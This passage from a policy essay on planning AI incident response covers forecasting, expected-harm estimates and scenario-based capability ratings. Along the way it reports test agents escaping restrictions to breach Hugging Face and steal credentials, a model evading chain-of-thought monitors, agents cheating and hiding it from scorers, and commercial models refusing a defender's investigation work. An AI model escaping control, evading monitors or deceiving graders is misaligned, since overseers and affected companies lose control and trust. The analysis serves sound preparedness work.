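Although puzzle games do not measure danger directly, a planner who assumed in March that AI agents would cope badly with unfamiliar systems would have had to drop that assumption by September, before many governments could have approved a budget based on it. Progress is also uneven across developers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of only 5.81% for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October. A few developers may therefore have the most capable systems for a time, which makes their own tests an important place to look for problems.

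Geography is little help to responders. The agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's research systems through other companies' services, and took credentials from servers in four regions over a weekend. Anyone with a satellite can see an army massing at a border, but the warnings in this case were in one company's internal records, where the other potential responders could not see them.

### Harm without hostile intent

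Analysts studied Soviet intentions because a war would have begun with somebody's decision. An AI incident can begin without anyone intending harm. US agencies now call this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", their name for very capable AI. The term is defined in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). In such an incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep people in charge.

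"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal plants a hidden command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review interpret the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The agencies also point out that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent might cause harm without hacking, for example by making unauthorised payments or moving physical equipment.

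The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition because the agents broke through OpenAI's restrictions and nobody had told them to. Individual agents are harder to classify. One recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted the word "GO". It is unclear whether such a message counts as direction from an adversary under the definition. The definition is also broader than loss of control, since it includes actions that an operator can easily stop. It excludes deliberate misuse.

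A coalition also needs to prepare for misuse. *AI Incident Management*, an earlier presentation by NIST staff (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026), proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm that AI causes through either misuse or malfunction. Grouping misuse with malfunction suits the first hours of an incident, when responders may not know which they are facing. Hugging Face had to close the same holes and replace the same passwords whether the attacker was a criminal gang or a runaway test. The cause matters later, because police can arrest a gang, while a developer has to stop the test and find out what went wrong with the model.

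Investigators do have evidence that Cold War analysts lacked, because many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on that test. Such evidence may also become less reliable. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

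### Deterrence and defence

Deterrence by punishment works on people and states that can foresee a penalty and want to avoid it. It has no settled meaning for a malfunctioning system. ExploitGym warned agents that they would fail if they used any method except the intended one. Many cheated anyway and looked for ways to hide it. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. As far as their reasoning showed, their aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer. The threatened penalty influenced these agents, but it encouraged concealment. People sometimes react in the same way, which is why governments also rely on inspections and police. It is still unclear what would reliably deter an AI agent.

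Governments can deter the people responsible for a system, for example by making developers liable for the damage it does. Liability gives developers a reason to test more carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet after an incident, which is a problem for a coalition that depends on early reports.

Defenders also rely on the technology they are defending against. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion and then to analyse the attacker's log, finishing the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models for this work, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

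Decisions about access to AI therefore affect both attackers and defenders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A defender without approval would have to find such flaws by other means. If a coalition ordered a dangerous model offline during an incident, it might also shut down some of its members' defences. NATO did not face this problem when it planned to destroy Soviet tanks, because its own troops were not using them.

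### Where the older methods still apply

Many AI threats still come from ordinary adversaries. A state that uses AI to hack power companies has a capital city, a budget and interests that other governments can threaten. A criminal who uses AI for fraud can go to prison. Faster tools make these opponents more dangerous, but intelligence services and police already know how to study them.

Adversaries were adapting to defenses before AI. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox distinguish terrorist attacks from mechanical failures, such as a pump breaking, whose frequency engineers can estimate. Terrorists research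 their options before choosing one, and they may know things that the defender does not. The probabilities that guide their choice can therefore differ from the defender's, even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated.

Suppose a coalition's experts estimate a 70% chance that hackers will attack hospitals and a 30% chance that they will attack water companies, and the coalition spends its whole budget on protecting hospitals. Hackers who learn of this will attack the water companies instead, and the estimate will be wrong because the coalition acted on it. Brown and Cox recommend defences that hold up under the various probabilities attackers might act on, which is close to the reasoning behind capabilities-based planning.

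Their argument also applies, to some extent, to malfunctioning AI. When OpenAI rebuilt the software that its agents had misused in early July, other agents found new routes to the internet and set up a new message board by 8 July. The agents had no hostile purpose, but a planner who treated the problem as an ordinary equipment fault would have expected the repair to hold.

Some parts of AI development also change slowly enough to be counted. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, and large data centres need land, electricity and construction crews. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues give this as one reason activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Computing power is less of a constraint once a developer has published a model, because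 people can then run it, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, on far less hardware than it took to train.

Laboratory work slows a biological attack in a similar way. Someone with expert advice from a model still has to obtain materials and equipment, grow the organism and find a way to spread it. Better advice may prevent some failures, but it does not make cells grow faster. Each purchase may also leave a record. Threat-based planning therefore suits biological attacks better than it suits agents on a computer network, which can move from one company's systems to another's in a day.

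### What changes for the planner

A coalition that had rehearsed only for a cyberattack by a hostile state would have practised tracing the attack abroad and deciding how to retaliate, whereas the quickest remedy in July was for OpenAI to stop its own test. But rehearsing only for runaway tests would leave members unprepared for a state that has its own data centres and does not want to stop. Members need some first steps that work before anyone knows the source of an attack, such as a quick way to ask every developer whether the attacking agents might be its own. They also need to check their assumptions about model capabilities every few months.

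Davis's method of capabilities-based planning compares ways to improve the planner's own forces, on the assumption that those forces are not the source of the threat. An unneeded squadron of aircraft, for example, wastes money but does not endanger the country that bought it. That assumption may not hold in an AI coalition, because the companies that supply many of the response capabilities also run systems that may cause the incident. If they respond by deploying more AI agents, they may add to the danger.

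Armed forces face a version of this problem. The United States protects its nuclear weapons against accidents and misuse with coded locks and a rule that nobody may work on a weapon alone. But it can largely treat this as a safety matter, separate from how many weapons it needs to face an enemy. A coalition cannot separate the two, so its planner has to check whether each response capability would still work if the member providing it were the source of the trouble. A plan that relied on OpenAI's monitoring to raise the alarm would have failed in July. As a partial safeguard, the October guidance recommends checking important facts with people and with models from outside the family involved.

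The planner can also reduce the threat at its source, which Cold War planners could do only through arms control. After the break-in, OpenAI put its largest planned training run of a particular kind on hold while it tested its safeguards. Davis's tables, which compare improvements in a force with their cost in dollars, have no obvious place for such a pause. Unless the planner lists pauses alongside equipment and drills, members will compare only things they can buy.

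## Deciding how much to rely on threat forecasts

To plan for particular threats, a coalition has to predict which ones will arrive, roughly when, and in what form. Getting any of these wrong can waste the preparation. But even if the coalition makes no predictions, it still has to decide which safety measures to prioritize, so its planners need to know how much each measure depends on a forecast and how much to trust that forecast.

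### A pandemic plan for the wrong virus

Britain's pandemic preparations show that planners can be right about the kind of threat and still prepare badly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that arrived was caused by a coronavirus, which people without symptoms could pass on. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the preparations had not allowed for this and that the response failed as a result. Antiviral drugs for influenza, for example, do not work against coronaviruses, and asking people with symptoms to stay at home does not stop infected people who feel well from spreading the virus.

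The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the government's 2011 influenza strategy for concentrating on the effects of an outbreak and neglecting ways to stop its spread. It also recommended that officials stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already advised them in 2023 to prepare for a wider range of scenarios and pay more attention to how risks are connected.

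The forecast was still useful. Planners who had ranked pandemics low would probably have done worse, and protective equipment bought for influenza also helps against other respiratory diseases. The mistake was to prepare for only one version of the threat. An AI coalition would make the same mistake if it ranked cyberattack first and then rehearsed for only one kind of attacker.

### How a risk register can leave out new dangers

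Officials who rank threats by likelihood also need rules about which threats to include. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public register, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021. By the 2023 edition of the public register, the government had extended the two-year period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but kept it for deliberate attacks.

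A two-year assessment period is too short for some defences. Suppose officials expect AI-aided biological attacks to become practical in four years, and a new vaccine factory might take all four years to build. The assessment would exclude the threat until it was two years away, when it may be too late to start building the factory.

The likelihood floor can exclude a threat for a different reason, which is a lack of evidence. An official who wants to include floods can point to past floods, but a new danger has no such record. It may therefore drop out because nobody can show that it is likely enough, even if nobody has shown that it is unlikely. When people do estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, they usually put it above the floor. The lowest of the tournament estimates for 2030 that Saeri and colleagues cite is 0.01%, or about 1 in 80,000 a year over eight years.

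Britain's register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible emergency in itself. The government now supplements its rankings with a separate assessment of national response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues consider that assessment the only current way for AI emergencies to enter British planning.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Those 2030 estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, some experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

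| What AI systems achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

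Planners have only weak grounds for moving every forecast of AI progress earlier. Doing so would have helped here, but four related questions are a small sample, and the same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. For instance, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The AI questions also measured progress rather than harm, and people can predict a model's test score correctly but be wrong about whether anyone will use the model in an attack.

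Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

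Planners in a divided coalition most want to know whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe, but the tournament gives them little help. The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. An excellent record on short-range forecasts is therefore not enough reason to let one member settle a disagreement about extinction risk.

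Later panels have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most of the experts said that AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but AI reached it in early 2025.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The survey of 277 experts closed on 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Fourteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which he had found with the company's AI. A planner who took the forecast to mean that there were years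 to prepare would have been wrong, although the early result does not make 60% a bad estimate, since the experts were asked only about 2040.

### The November 2026 revision

Forecasters who follow AI full-time also change their minds quickly. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, regularly forecasts when AI will automate AI research. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

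In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely moved and that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), responding to METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

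All of them now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a leading company will be able to do its research better using only AI than using only the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

The new forecast may prove correct, but most people cannot check the evidence for it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's estimate had a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

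Governments have the same difficulty. On 30 November the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that AI-driven research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They acknowledged that they did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be, and that many of their figures came from developers' internal estimates (Inc. Russia, 2026). In a coalition, the members with the most to gain or lose from a forecast may therefore also control the evidence for it.

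In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks fully automated AI research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but considers any plan inadequate if it needs more time than that. He also rejects plans that assume a crisis in 2027 and have no fallback if it comes later. A coalition can satisfy both conditions by preparing some measures immediately and choosing measures that will still be useful if the crisis comes late.

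### Why a coalition still needs forecasts

A coalition with a limited budget has to rank measures, which requires judging how likely different threats are. If it can afford either stronger hospital networks or a reserve of protective equipment, choosing one implies a forecast about which it will need. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) makes the general point that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Writing the forecast down at least lets other members challenge it.

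Using scenarios does not remove these judgements. Mengesha and colleagues count every scenario equally when they rate response capabilities, but they concede that a threat then gets more weight if more scenarios include it. In their example from American homeland security, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. If planners had counted all 15 equally, a capability useful only against terrorists would have appeared to help in 80% of possible futures, without anyone having to argue that terrorism was that likely. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit the problem by varying their scenarios along dimensions chosen in advance, but when several scenarios fit the same category, they keep the more severe ones.

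Some useful measures work against only one threat, such as a vaccine for a particular virus or software that detects intruders. A planner who always preferred general measures would never choose either. The vaccine may also take years to develop and test, so waiting for certainty about the threat would amount to deciding against it.

American defence planners eventually went back to planning against named opponents. The Department of Defense's National Defense Strategy of January 2018 made long-term competition with China and Russia its main priority, ahead of terrorism. The Department argued that America's military advantage was eroding as these rivals modernised their forces. Critics had long complained that capabilities-based planning gave no firm answer to how much was enough. Without a specific enemy to measure against, they said, planners struggled to rule anything out, and each armed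 service could present the programmes it already wanted as useful capabilities.

That criticism applies more to loose versions of the method than to Davis's, which tests forces against detailed scenarios and makes planners choose within a budget. The Department also returned to named threats after the evidence changed. In 2001 it could not say who its main opponent would be decades later, but by 2018 it thought it could. An AI coalition might likewise start planning against named threats in one class while the other classes remain uncertain.

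Forecasters also do well on many questions outside AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Skilled forecasters can also predict further ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

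AI systems have made this kind of forecasting much cheaper. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. A coalition could therefore update hundreds of short-range forecasts every week, such as whether a type of fraud will increase next month.

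Planners often need answers to harder, conditional questions, such as how much restricting access to a model would reduce attacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year ago, and that researchers are still preparing a better test. Long-range forecasts are also largely untested. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far on a leading benchmark are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in making this point because it sells human forecasts, but questions about distant events necessarily take longer to resolve.

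### Putting a number on expected harm

The strongest quantitative case for planning around threats comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want developers to use comparable safety thresholds, and they propose expected harm as the common measure for misuse. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

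They compare the results with and without a given model for each kind of attack, attribute the difference to AI, and add up the differences.

One of their examples is ransomware against large companies. They assume that without AI, criminals would make 50,000 attempts a year, half of which would succeed at a cost of $4 million each, causing $100 billion of harm. They then assume that access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of which would succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs.

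Anterola and colleagues repeat the calculation for ten kinds of attack and then adjust the total for who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only customers the developer has vetted | $0.32 billion |
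| Only the developer's staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, a sum California law uses to define a catastrophic incident. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while the table adds up a year of mostly small crimes. To bring the figure for public access below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would otherwise be.

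The inputs are much weaker than the precise totals suggest. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to that total. They also chose the adjustments for different kinds of access without measurements to support them. When they estimate the chance of a successful network takeover by multiplying the chances for each phase, they get 8.4% instead of 60%.

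They therefore claim only that the extra harm from public access to such a model exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. This test varies the starting total for cybercrime but leaves their guesses about AI's effect unchanged. At the central estimate, those guesses would have to be 68 times too high to reverse the result. Their calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. Even if defenders cancelled all the extra harm from less skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain.

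The proposed safety threshold is based on test results rather than these dollar figures. It applies when a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, which no model had done before 2026. Rivals can accept an observed test result more easily than a disputed estimate of damage.

The formula is still useful to a coalition because members can use it to identify which number they disagree about. A government may expect more attempts while a developer expects fewer successes, and different evidence is relevant to each. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting these quantities in a Bayesian network, a model that updates related probabilities as evidence arrives. The paper's examples show why updating matters. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from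 17 organisations in a month. By November, investigators had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

### Why biological attacks get no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but do not produce an estimate. In the cyber case, they can compare each part of the formula with incident records or tests. Successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they would kill. Experts can offer careful judgements, but they have no record of attacks to correct them against.

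One way to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds is to divide it into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Suppose an AI model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%. The overall chance only doubles, so if difficult laboratory work had kept it at one in a million, it becomes two in a million. This is reassuring as long as AI helps mainly with information. The stages that depend on materials and practical skill still hold most attackers back, but Anterola and colleagues see signs that automated laboratories and biological design tools are weakening these barriers.

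Alternative routes also weaken the reassurance. If an attacker can try two independent routes at one stage, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Planners who considered only one route would underestimate the risk.

Existing tests do not settle how much AI models help would-be attackers. A RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with help from an earlier generation of models and plans they made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's later trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less useful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures were published without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. No single test covers the whole attack process, leaves room to measure further progress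 in models, and lets outsiders repeat it.

The risk could still be large, but without the missing number a planner cannot rank biological defences against cyber defences by expected harm. The planner has to justify them instead by how bad an attack could be and how long the defences take to build.

### When a specific measure is worth the bet

A forecast justifies a specific measure only if it is likely enough to be right. Suppose a coalition can afford either a specific measure against the forecast threat or a general measure that costs the same. On an invented scale, the specific measure is worth 80 if the forecast is right and 10 if it is wrong, while the general one is worth 50 either way. If *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, the specific measure has an expected value of 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 70*p*. That exceeds 50 only when *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57%.

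Members need to resolve a disagreement about *p* only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of 57%. If a government puts *p* at 90% and a developer puts it at 60%, both should choose the specific measure. If their estimates are 50% and 10%, both should choose the general one.

The break-even point depends heavily on the values. If the general measure were worth only 30, a 29% chance would justify the specific one. If the specific measure prevented a disaster and was worth 1,000 when the forecast was right, the break-even chance would drop to 4%. A coalition can therefore sensibly prepare for a severe threat that most members think unlikely, if general measures would do little against it.

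But a forecast has to be right about the details that make the measure work. Suppose coalition members put the chance of a serious biological attack at 80%, and the chance that a particular vaccine would match the organism at 60%. The vaccine is useful only if both hold, and the chance of that is 48%. With the original values, the coalition should therefore choose the general measure. Attackers can lower that chance further by switching targets.

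The calculation also assumes that members are willing to judge a plan by its average over good and bad outcomes. Those who cannot agree on the odds at all may prefer to compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan would have.

### A rule for using forecasts

A planner can take each proposed measure through four questions:

1. Does it help against several threat classes? If so, the coalition can fund it without agreeing on which threat is likeliest, and use forecasts mainly to decide how much to buy.
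2. If it helps against only one, could the coalition build it after receiving a warning? If there would be time, members should wait and agree on the signpost that will start the work.
3. If there would not be time, is there a first stage that the coalition could reverse or reuse? Members can pay for a design, a draft law or an option to buy on the strength of a fairly weak forecast.
4. If only a large and irreversible commitment would work, does the forecast clear the break-even point? The weaker the evidence, the larger the margin members should require.

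For the fourth question, members should give more weight to incident records and repeated tests than to expert opinion, and more weight to forecasts for the next few months than to forecasts for the next decade. When the evidence is mostly opinion, they should check whether even their lower estimates are above the break-even point. If only some estimates are above it, the members who are convinced can pay for the measure themselves, so that the doubters neither fund it nor block it.

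A procedure for shutting down rented machines passes at the first question. Screening synthetic DNA orders does not, and it needs laws and equipment that take time to put in place. The coalition could start with a common technical standard and draft legislation, then decide later whether to pay for universal screening. A large stockpile of vaccine against one named organism reaches the fourth question because the vaccine takes years to produce and has no other use. Before buying it, members would need to estimate the chance of an attack and the chance that the attacker would use that organism.

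## Deriving response capabilities from a set of scenarios

To find measures that help against several threat classes, a planner needs a varied set of scenarios, a list of actions responders might take, and a consistent way to judge each action in each scenario. In their August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to AI. They rated too few capabilities for anyone to plan from their results, but other planners can copy the procedure and improve it.

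### Choosing scenarios for variety

The pilot covers loss of control, cyber incidents, biological incidents and power concentration, in which AI helps a small group gain or keep control over everyone else. The researchers preferred threat classes with a clear starting event or tangible harm, because planners can then say when a crisis begins and where responders could step in.

For each class, they chose three questions with two possible answers each, which they call axes, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers.

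| Threat class | Questions whose answers vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI already begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the user have authority? Do few or many have the AI? |
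| Cyber | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do few or many have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

In the biological class, for example, one combination might be a lone attacker using a model that anyone can download, and another might be an accident at a licensed laboratory that uses a restricted model. A planner who imagined only the attacker would probably think of screening DNA orders but might forget laboratory inspections.

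The axes limit what planners can find. None of the six in the pilot covers how fast an incident moves, which country it starts in, or whether responders can reach the machines involved. A coalition would want to add at least two axes, one for whether a member controls the machines and one for whether a member's own system caused the incident. For the Hugging Face break-in, the answer to both would have been yes.

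American homeland security planners also wanted a broad set of scenarios, but they chose theirs by discussion and ended up with 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the White House council that wrote the scenarios left out events for which responders already had well-tested capabilities, and events that would need only some of the capabilities already covered. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. Officials told GAO that they worried less about natural disasters because they had long experience with them and good data on them. Some state and local officials questioned whether planning should be based on so many terrorist attacks.

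The imbalance did less damage because different emergencies require many of the same capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities derived from the scenarios were useful in all kinds of emergency, and the Department of Homeland Security calculated that responders would need to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the scenario. One expert said that responders at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 combined their ordinary routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

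The bias was stronger in prevention, where all five specialised capabilities concerned terrorism. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, but inspectors can prevent many industrial accidents, which the council had left out of its scenarios. An AI coalition with an unbalanced set of scenarios might likewise produce a reasonable list of response measures but a poor list of preventive ones.

### Turning scenarios into a list of capabilities

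The American planners listed every task that any of the 15 scenarios would require and removed duplicates, which left more than 1,600. From these they picked about 300 critical tasks, which they grouped into the 36 capabilities. The final version, the Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007), has 37. The capabilities range from search and rescue to "mass prophylaxis", which means getting preventive medicine to everyone affected in time to save lives.

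The list sets out each capability's intended outcome, tasks, required resources and who is responsible. It treats a capability as a combination of planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises, so stored medicine does not count if nobody has practised distributing it. The Department of Homeland Security held four national workshops and consulted more than 120 national associations, a broader effort than the hurried start that Caudle had criticised two years earlier.

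Mengesha and colleagues used a shorter method. They define each capability as a function that a government applies to a target, and they built their list by combining functions with targets. For example, applying "contain" to "deployment" means cutting off a model that people are already using, while applying it to "compute" means cutting off the machines. They took four targets from earlier research on AI governance and added seven that a crisis response might need to act on. They drew the functions from standard guides to handling computer security incidents and from proposals for AI emergencies. The resulting list has 65 capabilities, and they do not consider it complete.

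Describing capabilities this way makes them easy to compare, since planners can ask about the same pair in every scenario, but it also hides some important differences. Containing deployment could mean blocking one customer or switching off a service that millions of people use, and a planner who accepts the first may well reject the second.

### Rating each capability in each scenario

The raters give each capability up to five ratings per scenario. They first rate whether the capability applies to the scenario and, if it doesn't, leave the rest blank.

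| Rating | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable (*A*), yes or no | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable (*D*), yes or no | Could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation? |
| Necessary (*N*), yes or no | Would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it? |
| Effectiveness (*E*), 1 to 3 | Does it make no noticeable difference (1), help partly (2), or change the course of the crisis (3)? |
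| Side effects (*X*), 1 to 3 | Does using it cost only money and effort (1), do significant harm (2), or do severe harm (3)? |

Harm is severe if it lasts for years after the government stops using the capability, or if it falls on people who faced little of the original risk. The researchers write down their reasons before they score, and they rate effectiveness and side effects separately because a shutdown can be both very effective and very damaging, and a single score would not show this.

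Ratings also depend on when a government acts. The researchers divide each scenario into moments and look for the earliest one when three conditions hold: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action can reach its target. They rate the capability's effectiveness, necessity and side effects as of that moment.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented machines at midnight. Its developer notices at 3 a.m. and tells the government at 6 a.m., and by 9 a.m. the model has spread to a second cloud company. A shutdown order is needed from midnight, but the government doesn't know that until 6 a.m., so raters judge the order as if officials issued it at 6 a.m.

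To decide whether the government could improvise the order, raters look at the last moment before delay would make it less effective or more harmful, which here is just before 9 a.m. A government with no legal order ready would have three hours to produce one, so the raters would probably conclude that it had to prepare in advance.

When capabilities depend on each other, the researchers rate each one as if the capabilities it relies on are missing and those that rely on it are working. They would therefore judge the shutdown order as if the government had no special arrangement for early warning, and an early-warning arrangement as if the government could act on what it learned.

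### Turning ratings into priorities

Once planners have a table of ratings, they apply a decision rule to it. Each rule states what makes a capability worth having, and planners count the scenarios in which the capability qualifies. The two formulas that Mengesha and colleagues use as examples are:

no-regret = |{*s* : *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2}|

insurance = |{*s* : *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *S* ≥ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of", and *s* stands for a scenario. The no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which the capability applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm. *S* is the severity of the scenario: 1 for a national or systemic crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. The insurance score is the number of scenarios of severity 2 or 3 in which the capability helps and nothing can replace it. Another rule, "decisive-only", counts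 the scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects (*E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2).

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It has four scenarios and two capabilities, both of which apply in every scenario. The first capability is a joint contact line that lets developers, cloud companies and governments reach each other at any hour. The second is a compelled shutdown, in which a government orders a company to switch off a model.

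| Scenario | Severity | Contact line | Compelled shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto a cloud company's machines | 3 | *E* = 2, *X* = 1, necessary | *E* = 3, *X* = 2, necessary |
| Criminals attack hospitals through a developer's online service | 1 | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 3, *X* = 2 |
| Someone plans a biological attack with a downloaded model | 2 | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 1, *X* = 1 |
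| A foreign state runs a stolen model in its own data centres | 2 | *E* = 2, *X* = 1, necessary | *E* = 1, *X* = 1 |

The contact line helps somewhat in every scenario. The shutdown order is decisive in the first two scenarios but useless in the others, where it cannot reach the machines. The hospital scenario doesn't require the shutdown order because the developer could block the criminals' accounts without it.

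| Rule | Contact line | Compelled shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 4/4 | 2/4 |
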